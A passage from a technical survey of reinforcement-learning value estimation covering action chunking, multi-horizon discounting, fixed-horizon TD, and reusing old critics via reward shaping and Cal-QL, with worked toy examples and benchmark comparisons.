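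Li, Park and Levine (2025) show in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that the chunked target is unbiased if the recorded actions don't depend on the states the agent sees during the chunk. They also bound the error when this condition holds only approximately. Their method trains a critic on long chunks, then a second critic that estimates the best value a shorter chunk can reach if the agent extends it well to full length. The policy only has to choose the short chunk, which can be a single action, so it can react quickly. The method outperformed those they compared it with on the six hardest OGBench environments in their study.

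Chunk-Guided Q-Learning (CGQ) keeps a one-step critic and policy but adds a penalty that draws the critic toward a separately trained chunked critic. Song and colleagues tested it on OGBench datasets with fewer than a billion transitions. The table gives success rates in percent for some of their tasks. The one-step method is FQL, which keeps its policy close to a model of the recorded behaviour.

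| Task | One-step FQL | Q-chunking | Decoupled Q-chunking | CGQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 10 | 83 | 2 | 94 |
| Four cubes | 17 | 45 | 56 | 82 |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 100 | 63 | 100 | 99 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 79 | 20 | 71 | 67 |
| Medium maze, humanoid | 58 | 4 | 93 | 34 |

Chunking helps a great deal with the cubes but does badly in the mazes. CGQ averaged 76% across the six manipulation tasks, compared with 38% for FQL, but only 35% across the three maze tasks, compared with 49% for FQL. Song and colleagues attribute CGQ's maze results to a poor chunked critic that passes its errors on to the one-step critic. Decoupled Q-chunking did much better in the mazes with a policy that chose one action at a time. It scored only 2% with three cubes, but this may be because the datasets were small and Li and colleagues designed it for much larger ones. Some of the other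 scores come from earlier papers, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

These results don't support a single best chunk length. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains separate critics for several lengths. The critics for shorter chunks use the longest-chunk critic to estimate the value of everything after the chunk, so they don't need to propagate that value back through a long chain of their own backups.

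### Extending a target only where the record is good

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the best target length depends on the quality of the recorded actions. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and each backup adds a random error of size 1. With one-step targets, the value estimate at the start of the task has a typical error of √1,000, or about 32. Ten-step targets need only 100 backups, which reduces this error to 10. But if the recorded actions are worse than the target policy's by 0.01 on average, the longer targets also add a bias of about 9, for a combined error of about 13. If the recorded actions are worse by 0.1, the bias is about 90 and one-step targets are better.

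In the combination lock task, Xu and colleagues randomly replaced some recorded actions with wrong ones. Even at a rate of 0.2% per action, which left 88% of full 64-step sequences intact, the error of 64-step learning rose sharply, while one-step learning was unaffected.

At every recorded step, their own method, HQL, samples several alternative actions from a model of the recorded behaviour. It extends the target only if the critic's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as its estimate for the best alternative. Otherwise, it uses the critic's estimate from that point on. On the corrupted locks, HQL had a lower error than either fixed length.

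Xu and colleagues also evaluated HQL on six sets of OGBench tasks, with further training in the environment after the offline phase. HQL's average success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for eight-step targets and 45% for Q-chunking. Without the test for recorded actions, HQL had the lowest average of the TD methods. Combining the test with action chunks raised the average to 81%.

In HQL, 77% of targets contained only one reward and another 17% contained two. The average length was about 1.3 steps, so the number of backups along a trajectory fell by only about a quarter. This reduction is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing which targets to extend matters more than extending them far. HQL uses the critic to evaluate the recorded actions, so if the critic ranks actions wrongly, HQL may also extend the wrong targets.

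### Hierarchical policies

A long task can be difficult for the policy even when the values are right. In a maze, the best next movement of a robot's joints may depend on the entire route to a distant goal. A hierarchical policy splits this problem between a high-level policy, which picks a subgoal some steps ahead, and a low-level policy, which chooses the movements to reach it.

Park and colleagues found that a hierarchy helped even without a value function, with hierarchical behavioural cloning doing much better than ordinary behavioural cloning on some tasks. In the eight-cube task, methods without a hierarchical policy had trouble scoring above zero, so accumulated value errors are not the only cause of the plateau there.

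SHARSA combines a hierarchical policy with a longer reward window. It samples several subgoals from a model of the recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The high-level critic bootstraps n steps at a time and learns the value of the recorded behaviour. Its targets take no maximum over actions, which removes one source of overestimation. The low-level policy imitates recorded actions, and a variant, double SHARSA, uses a second critic to choose among them. SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods that made real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them with a billion transitions.

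Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC also improved its scores on many tasks, with no change to the network or the training objective. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, an n-step version of FQL averaged 35% on manipulation tasks, slightly below the one-step version. The benefit of a longer window evidently depends on the data and the task.

### Dividing the distance in half

All these methods still carry value along the trajectory in fixed or limited jumps. With chunks of 10 actions, carrying value across 4,000 steps takes 400 successive backups. Transitive RL instead combines two learned distances into a longer one, so the longest distance it can estimate may double with every round.

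The method applies to tasks in which the agent must reach a goal g from a state s as quickly as possible and chance plays no part. If the shortest route takes d steps and the agent receives 1 on arrival, the value of s for that goal is γᵈ. A route through an intermediate state w can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

with equality if w lies on a shortest route. The learner raises V(s, g) toward the highest such product. Starting from single steps, it can learn distances of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. A distance of 4,096 takes 12 successive rounds with ideal midpoints, compared with about 4,096 for one-step TD. Park and colleagues prove that the number of rounds still grows only logarithmically with random midpoints, in the ideal case of a table.

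Searching all states for the best midpoint would bring back overestimation, because the maximum would select pairs of mistakenly high values. Transitive RL therefore considers only states between s and g on the same recorded trajectory, and replaces the strict maximum with a training loss biased toward higher values. Performance fell substantially when Park and colleagues drew midpoints from anywhere instead. Two earlier methods based on the same inequality had success rates between 0% and 2% on the long tasks.

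Fewer rounds do not necessarily reduce the total error. If every combination adds 0.1 steps to the estimated distance, a route of 4,096 steps still requires 4,095 combinations, and the errors from both halves add up at each one. The total error is then about 410 steps, the same as with one-step TD. Value can spread quickly because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the route, but any gain in accuracy depends on how large the errors are at each scale and whether they cancel.

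Transitive RL solved 97% of the 20-button puzzles, compared with 19% for one-step TD and 47% for Monte Carlo learning. In the humanoid maze, Monte Carlo learning did as well as Transitive RL, at 79%. The best n-step method, with n chosen separately for each task from six values between 1 and 100, also matched Transitive RL. The main advantage of Transitive RL over n-step learning was that it didn't require choosing n. Park and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to general rewards and how to learn unbiased values in tasks where chance matters.

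### The same trade-off in safety values

A value function can also predict the worst moment ahead instead of a sum of rewards. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a function to predict when a humanoid robot will fall or collide. A danger signal is above zero when the robot's state is unsafe, and the safety value is the highest level the signal will reach from now on. The usual one-step target is the higher of the current signal and the estimate for the next state, so errors in that estimate can pass backward, as in Q-learning.

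λ-Reachability draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1−λ), and uses the highest signal it observed over those steps. At λ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps. It then includes the value estimate for the state it has reached, but only with probability δⁿ. This makes the update converge for any δ below 1. When the target leaves the estimate out, it ignores all danger beyond the observed steps. At δ = 0.99 and n = 100, this happens 63% of the time, so the method needs windows that are long enough to contain the danger itself.

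Chen and colleagues tested the method on balance and collision avoidance, in simulation and on a real robot. The values it learned separated safe states from unsafe ones better than those of one-step methods, and gave better estimates of how close the robot was to danger. As with the lambda-return, a longer window makes the targets noisier.

### Where one-step critics remain competitive

In Song and colleagues' comparison, one-step FQL solved every 9-button puzzle and scored highest in the large maze for the four-legged robot. Standard methods also did well on Park and colleagues' smaller tasks. One-step bootstrapping therefore doesn't always prevent learning from recorded data, and the number of steps alone doesn't predict where it will fail. CRL, which avoids TD updates, reached 62% in the giant humanoid maze but solved almost none of the puzzles.

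Better-trained critics can also close part of the gap. Larger batches, longer training and penalties on large weights each improved SAC+BC in the humanoid maze. *floq* (2025) presents a critic that computes its value estimate in several steps, with a training signal at each one. This critic outperformed critics with deeper networks or more ensemble members on commonly used offline tasks. The paper leaves combining it with horizon reduction to future work, so it is unclear how much of the failure on very long tasks such critics could fix.

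Shortening the horizon also faces a theoretical objection. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways it can make the best policy impossible to identify. A critic with fewer backups may accumulate less error but still miss a distinction needed for the decision.

### When a wrong value leads to a wrong choice

Large value errors don't always change behaviour. In the combination lock, suppose every backup adds 0.1 to the estimate. This has the same effect as reducing the penalty for each step from 1 to 0.9. The start of a lock with 4,096 states is then overestimated by about 410, but the correct action still looks better in every state because it leads to the goal sooner.

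Uneven errors are more dangerous. In the first state, a wrong action adds only one step, while reaching the goal takes about 4,095. An error of slightly more than 1 in the difference between the two actions' estimated values is enough to reverse the choice, and an agent that always picks the wrong action there never gets any further.

When paths differ in length, even uniform errors can change which action the learner picks. In the earlier two-action task, action A gives a reward of 1 immediately and action B leads to a reward on the fourth step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and B's reward is 1, so B is worth 0.73 and A is the better choice. B's value passes through three backups that use an estimate. If each backup adds an error of 0.15, the estimate for B rises to 1.14 and the learner picks B. If B's reward is 1.5 instead, B is worth 1.09 and is the better choice, but an error of −0.05 in each backup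 lowers its estimate to 0.96 and the learner picks A.

In the second case, the learner looks myopic although its discount factor is still 0.9. With the same errors and a payment of 10, it would choose B. Its critic contains information about the late reward, but that information is too distorted for the learner to choose correctly when the options are close in value.

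## One Atari agent with many discount factors: what is shared between short and long horizons

Most value learners have a single discount factor, but a network can also learn values for several at once, giving it both short-horizon and long-horizon estimates. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent of this kind. Whether the short-horizon estimates in such an agent pick up long-range value depends on what they share with the long-horizon ones, which may be hidden layers, update targets or experience.

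### Hyperbolic values from ordinary ones

Fedus and colleagues wanted an agent that discounts the future the way people and animals seem to. With a fixed γ, every extra day of delay cuts a reward's weight by the same fraction, so the choice between $1 million on one day and $1.1 million on the next doesn't depend on how far away the two days are. But many people would take the million today over the larger sum tomorrow, and would wait the extra day if both dates were a year off. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal by giving a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness. At k = 0.25 per day, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth $880,000 now, less than the million today. If both dates are a year further away, the larger sum is worth about $11,900 now and the smaller one about $10,800.

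Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting can be rational. If an agent has a known 1−γ risk of dying at each step, its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps away is γᵗ, and weighting the reward by that chance gives ordinary exponential discounting. If the agent doesn't know the size of the risk and its uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, its average chance of survival falls hyperbolically with t.

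TD learning can't learn hyperbolic values directly. At k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first step of delay halves a reward's weight and the second cuts it by only a third. The one-step target multiplies the whole value of the next state by one number, and no single number fits both steps. Fedus and colleagues got around this with an integral:

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ

At k = 1, the hyperbolic weight is the unweighted average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic value of a given policy is therefore the average of its exponentially discounted values, each of which TD learning can learn. The agent learns a limited number of these values and approximates the average with a weighted sum.

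In the earlier two-action task, A gives a reward of 1 immediately and B leads to a reward of 10 on the fourth step. At k = 1, B's hyperbolic value is 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent chooses B. Every output with a discount factor below about 0.46 gives A the higher value, but the other outputs outweigh these in the sum, so the agent acts on long-range value.

The integral holds for one fixed policy. In Q-learning, if each output takes its own maximum, the outputs may be based on different later actions, so their sum may not equal the hyperbolic value of any single policy.

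Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in a small task with one decision. The agent chooses among paths, where path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end, and in each episode an unknown risk may stop it on the way. The weighted sum matched the true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor had an error of 0.566. A learner with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path, but its values were wrong, mainly in how they varied across paths. For example, with the task's k of 0.05, a path with 100 steps and a reward of 10 is worth 1.67, but the learner with γ = 0.975 values it at 0.80. The advantage of the weighted sum nearly disappeared when the risk came from a uniform distribution instead of the assumed exponential one. The errors were then 0.235 for the hyperbolic values and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

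### What raised the Atari scores

For Atari, Fedus and colleagues started from a version of Rainbow with three-step returns and prioritized replay. They gave the network a separate set of Q-values for each of ten discount factors up to 0.99. All ten sets use the same hidden layers, and each has its own final layer. Their agent, Hyper-Rainbow, picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the ten Q-values. It beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

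Hyper-Rainbow differs from Rainbow both in how it chooses actions and in what it learns. To separate the two effects, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same ten sets of values but acts only on the set with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow on the 19 games. Most of the gain therefore came from learning many horizons at once, an auxiliary task whose extra predictions help train the shared layers.

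Hyperbolic discounting could not have extended the agent's horizon much, because the largest of its ten discount factors is 0.99. A weighted sum of the ten values can give a reward t steps away at most 0.99ᵗ times the weight of an immediate reward. With the paper's setting of k = 0.01, true hyperbolic discounting would give a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.09, but the weighted sum can give it at most 0.00004. Multi-Rainbow acts only on the γ = 0.99 output, so it already has the longest horizon that the ten outputs allow.

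Across all 60 games, Multi-Rainbow's final score was higher than Rainbow's in 39, lower in 18 and equal in 3. Many of the differences are small, but a few are very large. The score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest and fell from about 21,600 to 900 in Private Eye. The same change improved C51, a simpler agent, in nine of ten games. These results don't show which of the shorter horizons helped, or why.

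### Building a long horizon out of short ones

Multi-Rainbow's outputs share layers, but each horizon learns its values separately. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, instead built the long-horizon value from the shorter ones. Their method, TD(Δ), takes a rising series of discount factors γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and learns only the differences between neighbouring value functions:

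W_z = V_z − V_(z−1), with W₀ = V₀

Adding up the differences from W₀ to W_z gives V_z. To find the target for W_z, write out the one-step equation for both values, with s as the current state, s′ as the next one and r as the reward between them:

W_z(s) = E[r + γ_z V_z(s′)] − E[r + γ_(z−1) V_(z−1)(s′)]

The reward cancels. Replacing V_z(s′) with V_(z−1)(s′) + W_z(s′) and collecting terms gives

W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_(z−1)) V_(z−1)(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

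This is an ordinary value equation in which the shorter-horizon value of the next state takes the place of the reward. In the two-action task, with γ₀ = 0 and γ₁ = 0.9, the parts are as follows:

| | Action A | Action B | 1st state after B | 2nd state | 3rd state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ (γ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| W₁ | 0 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| V₁ (γ = 0.9) | 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

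The reward of 10 first enters V₀ in the third state. It then enters W₁ in the second state as 0.9 × 10, and W₁'s own bootstrapping carries it back to B. Information flows only from shorter horizons to longer ones. An error in V₀ spreads into W₁, but W₁ doesn't affect V₀'s target, so the γ = 0 part stays myopic even though the long-horizon value depends on it.

Splitting the value does not by itself change learning. Romoff and colleagues prove that, for estimates that are linear in the features of the state, the sum of the parts changes exactly as an ordinary TD(λ) estimate would, provided that all parts use the same step size and the same product γλ, and that their sum starts equal to the ordinary estimate. The benefit must therefore come from giving the parts different settings. They set the reward window of each part to its discount horizon, so the parts with γ = 0, 0.5 and 0.75 use windows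 of 1, 2 and 4 steps. This reduces variance but adds bias, because the longer horizons depend on the shorter ones' errors. On the five-state ring that Kearns and Singh used, the method did as well as or significantly better than a single estimate.

The Atari results were mixed. Romoff and colleagues added TD(Δ) to PPO and ran it on nine difficult games with frequent rewards. In Hero, which gives about 13 rewards per 100 steps, the average score rose from about 21,000 to 29,100. Part of this gain came from the larger network, since PPO with a matching network reached 23,500. In Zaxxon, which gives about one reward per 100 steps, the score fell from about 7,400 to 400, or to 3,300 in a version that capped λ at 1. The score also fell in Wizard of Wor, another game with few rewards. Romoff and colleagues attribute these declines to a bias toward myopic returns. When they used only two horizons,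 either 3 and 100 steps or 12 and 100 steps, the results matched PPO's. In such games, almost no reward falls within the shortest horizons, so their value estimates contribute little to those for longer horizons.

### The discount factor as an input or a choice

A separate output for each discount factor means deciding in advance which ones to learn. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020), in *Gamma-Nets*, made the discount factor an input to the network, next to the state, so that one value estimate V(s, γ) can answer for any horizon in the trained range. At each update, the learner picks several discount factors and computes a TD error for each:

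δ = r + γV(s′, γ) − V(s, γ)

The target for each discount factor bootstraps from the network's estimate for that same discount factor, so the targets don't mix horizons. The estimates can still affect one another because they all use the same weights. Long-horizon values are usually larger and would otherwise dominate training, so Sherstan and colleagues scaled each loss by 1−γ. They also gave the network the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), as a second input, because discount factors such as 0.98 and 0.99 are nearly equal although their horizons are 50 and 100 steps.

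On data from a robot arm, the network predicted the speed of the shoulder joint more accurately than separate predictors at three of four discount factors, and slightly less accurately at γ = 0.99. On Atari, it was somewhat less accurate than networks trained for one discount factor each. Interpolating between those networks also predicted values at intermediate horizons more accurately than the shared network did. The policies were fixed throughout, so the experiments measured prediction accuracy, not how well the agent played.

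In *Agent57* (2020), the discount factor also affects which actions the agent takes during training. The agent learns a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on an exploration bonus. For each episode, a bandit algorithm selects one of these policies, favoring those that have recently earned high undiscounted game scores. In the two-action task, a policy with γ = 0 would earn 1 per episode and one with γ = 0.9 would earn 10, so the bandit would soon favor the second. Long-range consequences therefore affect the agent's behaviour through the choice of policy, without changing the target of any value estimate.

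Agent57 needed a great deal of experience to score well. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 3,100 in Alien after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. The successor presented in that paper scored 84,000 after a billion frames. Both agents combine many techniques, so these scores don't isolate the effect of choosing among discount factors.

### What a short-horizon output can pick up

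Suppose one network learns the two-action task at γ = 0.9 and also has a short-horizon output. The table shows the short-horizon output's estimates after training, according to what it shares with the long-horizon output.

| Shared with the long-horizon output | Discount factor of the short-horizon output | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
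| A hidden layer with two features | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| A hidden layer with one feature | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | B |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.27 | A |
| Target | 0.3 | 1 | 2.43 | B |
| Experience | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |

The shared hidden layer has to contain whatever the long-horizon output needs, including information about the late reward. The γ = 0 output still trains toward the immediate reward, so it learns to ignore that information. With two features per action, both outputs can fit their targets exactly.

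With only one feature per action, the outputs can't all match their targets. Each output multiplies the same number by its own weight, so two outputs with positive weights must rank the actions in the same order. The long-horizon values are larger and dominate the fit. Minimizing the total squared error gives the γ = 0 output values of 0.02 for A and 0.14 for B, so it ranks B above A even though its target for B was always 0.

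The short-horizon output can also distort the long-horizon one. Sherstan and colleagues describe learning values multiplied by 1−γ, which would turn the long-horizon targets for A and B into 0.1 and 0.73. The best fit with one feature then gives the γ = 0 output roughly the right values, 0.98 for A and 0.15 for B, but the long-horizon output is wrongly higher for A than for B. A shared layer with limited capacity favors whichever output contributes most to the loss. Real networks have hundreds of features, but they also have far more states to fit, so it is hard to predict how much of this distortion remains.

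With a shared target, the short-horizon output bootstraps from the long-horizon estimate of the next state. At γ = 0 this has no effect, since the target multiplies that estimate by zero. At γ = 0.3, a learner that bootstraps from its own estimates values B at 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 and chooses A. If it uses the long-horizon value of 8.1 for the next state instead, its target for B is 0.3 × 8.1 = 2.43 and it chooses B, as it would at any discount factor above about 0.12. This output discounts only the first step at its own rate and everything later at 0.9, so its low discount factor is a poor guide to its horizon. The preference for B is part of the fixed point, so unlike the distortion in a small hidden layer, it can't be removed by a larger network or more training.

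The outputs share experience, so if the long-horizon output chooses the actions, it also determines which states the short-horizon output learns about. Suppose the agent picks an action at random in a tenth of the episodes. Over 100 episodes, it follows B's path about 5 times if it prefers A and about 95 times if it prefers B. With a step size of 0.1, the γ = 0 estimate for the last state before the reward reaches 4.1 in the first case and nearly 10 in the second. The estimate for B itself stays at 0 in both cases.

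The short-horizon output therefore learns to predict immediate rewards accurately in states that a myopic agent would rarely visit, but it doesn't learn to prefer actions that lead there. The combined agent would choose B, but if the γ = 0 output took control, the agent would choose A in the next episode.

The short and long horizons also share replayed transitions. Multi-Rainbow averaged the TD errors of all its outputs to decide which stored transitions to replay, so errors at long horizons affected what the short-horizon outputs trained on. Fedus and colleagues studied Multi-Rainbow with and without prioritized replay in ten games, and prioritized replay hurt performance in four of them. In preliminary runs, setting the priorities from the largest discount factor alone seemed to work better.

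### Features that bootstrapping creates

How much a shared layer distorts a γ = 0 output depends on the features the layer learns. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) studies these features in a network whose last hidden layer feeds many linear value predictions under a fixed policy.

The result concerns eigenvectors of the transition matrix. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state so that the expected number one step later is always μ times the current one, where μ is the eigenvalue. If μ is close to 1, the expected number changes slowly, as it does for an eigenvector that distinguishes two rooms between which the agent rarely moves. With a small μ, it shrinks to near zero within a few steps.

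If the rewards follow such a pattern, the value function is the same pattern multiplied by 1/(1−γμ). At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for μ = 1 and about 2 for μ = 0.5, while at γ = 0 it is 1 for both. Long-horizon values therefore consist mostly of slow patterns, but immediate rewards can depend just as much on fast ones.

Le Lan and colleagues analysed a learner with a separate prediction task for each state and fewer features than states. When the eigenvalues of the state-transition matrix are real, the features can settle on any set of its eigenvectors, but every set except the slowest-decaying one is unstable. In simulations with random 50-state tasks, TD learning found the slowest-decaying eigenvectors, while Monte Carlo training generally found the features that best reconstruct the returns. The two methods agreed when moving from one state to another was always as likely as moving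 back.

Bootstrapped features don't always converge. In a cycle of three states, two features rotated indefinitely, although the values a TD learner could compute from them were equally accurate on average throughout.

At γ = 0, the next state drops out of the target, so the same equations give no preference for slow patterns. In a shared layer, that preference would come from the longer-horizon outputs. This suggests that a small layer could lose details that matter only for the next reward. However, the theory assumes a fixed policy and adjusts each state's features separately, which a real network can't do.

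The Gamma-nets experiments nearly test whether long-range value leaks into a γ = 0 output. Sherstan and colleagues always included γ = 0 in training and also trained separate networks for γ = 0 alone. But they report only the size of the prediction errors, not whether the estimates leaned toward long-range value. Both kinds of network also took their inputs from the hidden layer of a trained Rainbow agent, so even the separate networks used features shaped by a long-horizon learner. The Multi-Rainbow ablation compares game scores and doesn't measure leakage either. A direct test would compare pairs of states with the same next reward but different later rewards. If the γ = 0 predictions for the two states differ more in a shared network than in one trained from scratch at γ = 0, long-range value has leaked into the shared network's output.

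### Estimates that stop at a fixed step

A discount factor above 0 never excludes a distant reward completely. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, studied value functions that do. For each horizon h from 1 to some limit H, the learner keeps a separate estimate Vʰ of the rewards over the next h steps, where h is a label and not a power:

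Vʰ(Sₜ) ← Vʰ(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γVʰ⁻¹(Sₜ₊₁) − Vʰ(Sₜ)]

V⁰ is 0 everywhere, so V¹ learns the next reward, V² adds the one after it, and so on. Each estimate bootstraps only from the next shorter one, as in TD(Δ), but here the chain ends at V⁰. Rewards beyond step H can't enter any target, so in the two-action task a learner with H = 3 chooses A no matter how large the fourth-step reward is.

A fixed-horizon learner never uses an estimate in that estimate's own target, so the feedback that makes off-policy TD learning diverge can't sustain itself. In the earlier two-state example, the learner has one weight per horizon, and each moves toward 2γ times the weight for the next shorter horizon. The weight for h = 1 shrinks to 0 first, and the others follow.

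The weights can grow very large before they converge, so the estimates can be useless for a long time even though convergence is guaranteed. If all weights start at the same value, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the weight for h = 10 climbs to about 125 times its starting value after 80 updates. It is back near its starting value after 200 updates and close to 0 after 300. For h = 100, the peak is above 10²⁰.

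De Asis and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task with zero rewards on which ordinary off-policy TD learning diverges. With H = 100, the estimates were unstable at first but converged to the correct value of 0, consistently over 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. They also prove that a fixed-horizon version of Q-learning with linear estimates converges, provided that the policy collecting the data stays fixed and the estimates for shorter horizons are always closer to their final values than those for longer ones.

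On the Lunar Lander task, a fixed-horizon neural network with H = 64 improved more steadily than DQN without target networks, and its results varied much less between runs. DQN diverged immediately at γ = 1, while the fixed-horizon learner was far less sensitive to the choice of γ. Adding a target network helped DQN slightly, but it still did worse than the fixed-horizon learner. All 64 horizons used the same hidden layers, so a change made for one horizon could still affect the others. The stability argument assumes separate weights for each horizon, so it doesn't fully explain the result.

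A hard cutoff can help when the distant future is mostly noise. In a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time, the best policy took about 62 steps on average to reach the goal, but a learner with H = 16 did considerably better than learners with H = 32 or 48. A learner with H = 8 did poorly.

The main drawback is the number of estimates. A learner with H = 100 makes 100 updates per step instead of one, although it can make them in parallel. To approximate an ordinary value function at γ = 0.99 to within 1, with rewards between −1 and 1, it would need H = 459. When the learner only evaluates a fixed policy, n-step targets reduce the computation because it can skip the horizons in between. At H = 100 and n = 10, it needs 19 operations per step, counting both the rewards it adds up and the estimates it updates. This reduction is harder to get when the learner also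 has to find a good policy, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next. A learner that skips horizons lacks the estimates it needs to choose actions for the steps in between.

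## Starting from an old critic: value functions reused from earlier training

A learner that reuses a critic from an earlier training run starts with estimates that contain long-range value, before it has received any reward. Further training can replace the old values if they are only the starting point for the learner's own estimates, but it can't remove them if they stay in the update target or the reward.

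### How long an old value lasts

In the two-action task, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, a one-step learner that starts from zero needs to try B 21 times before it prefers the late reward of 10 to A's immediate 1. If it starts with a critic already trained on the same task, its estimates are 1 for A and 7.29 for B, so it chooses B from the first episode.

Suppose a learner with γ = 0 starts with the same values. Its target for B is the immediate reward of 0, so every try multiplies the estimate for B by 0.9. After 19 tries the estimate falls below 1, and the learner switches to A for good. Until then, it acts on a reward that arrives three steps later, even though it trains only on immediate rewards. In general, 0.9ᵐ of the old value remains after m visits, which is less than 1% from the 44th visit on. If the values are stored in a table, a state that the learner never visits keeps its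 old value.

Old values can last much longer when γ is above 0, because each target contains the next state's old value. A full sweep of backups replaces every estimate with its expected target, which is like updating a target network once. At γ = 0.99, it can take 459 sweeps to reduce the old values' contribution to 1% of its original size, or about 4,600 with a step size of 0.1. In the two-action task, four full sweeps erase the old values completely because every path soon ends.

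The old critic slows learning if the late reward drops from 10 to 0. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and updates in the order of visits, the learner tries B 61 times before it switches to A.

### An initial value works like a reward

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. They give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When these added rewards are discounted and summed along a path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. This leaves only −Φ of the first state, which the agent's actions don't affect.

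Shaping of this kind has the same effect as a change in the initial Q-values, as Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003. Imagine two Q-learners that go through the same experience. The shaped learner receives the extra rewards. The unshaped learner doesn't, but each of its initial estimates is higher by Φ(s). As long as this gap persists, the unshaped learner's TD error is

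r + γ[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where Q stands for the shaped learner's estimates. Moving the two potentials next to r turns this into the shaped learner's TD error. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap stays at Φ(s) forever. The gap is equal for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect any policy that depends only on differences between Q-values. Greedy choice and the usual exploration rules are policies of this kind.

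In the two-action task, let the potentials be the old state values: 7.29 for the starting state, then 8.1, 9 and 10 along B's path. The shaped reward for B is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0, and it stays 0 on every later step. The shaped reward for A is 1 − 7.29 = −6.29. If all estimates start at 0, trying A once lowers its estimate to −0.63, and the learner prefers B from then on. The unshaped learner starts with an estimate of 7.29 for both actions, and trying A once lowers A's estimate to 6.66. B leads by 0.63 in both cases, so starting from the old values steers the learner toward the late reward, as shaping does.

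*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies reward shaping on a 25 × 25 grid, with the optimal values as potentials. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of exactly 0, so if estimates start at 0, the learner can't distinguish that action from the alternatives until it has tried them. Learning is fastest when estimates start slightly below 0, because the first try of a best action then raises its estimate above the rest.

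*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. The proof assumes a table of values, potentials that depend only on the state, and identical experience. It also assumes that the learner and the shaping reward use the same discount factor γ. If γ is 0 for both, the shaping reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and so doesn't help the learner choose between them. If the shaping reward uses 0.9 but the learner uses 0, the extra rewards no longer cancel, and the learner permanently favors actions that lead to states with a high potential.

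Wiewiora also warns that a learner whose initial estimates are below the true values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic tasks, starting with estimates that are too high avoids this problem. Critics trained on recorded data usually have estimates that are too low, because many offline methods deliberately underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions.

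### Why a cautious critic loses performance at first

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an offline method whose training loss includes an extra term that lowers the values of actions its policy would choose and raises those of the recorded actions. When a learner trained this way begins to act in the environment, its performance often drops, and it needs much of its new experience just to recover. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced this "unlearning" to the scale of its value estimates.

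Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL estimates it at 2. During exploration, the agent tries an action worth only 5. The new data raise the estimate for this action toward 5, so it now looks better than the usual one, and the policy gets worse. The policy recovers only when the estimate for the usual action has risen too. In a task where a robot picks up an object and places it in a bowl, Nakamoto and colleagues found that the success rate recovered while the Q-values were moving into their true range.

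Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes the extra term to

E[max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))] − E[Q(s, a)]

The first average is over the policy's actions and the second is over the recorded ones. V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy μ, which in practice is the behaviour in the recorded data. If Q(s, a) is below V^μ(s), the maximum equals V^μ(s) and no longer depends on Q, so the term stops pushing the estimate down. In the example, a reference value of 6 would keep the estimate for the usual action near 6 or above. The action worth 5 would then no longer look better than the usual one, though an action worth 7 still could. The reference values come from the rewards recorded up to the end of each episode, so they don't contain the bootstrapping errors that build up in long tasks.

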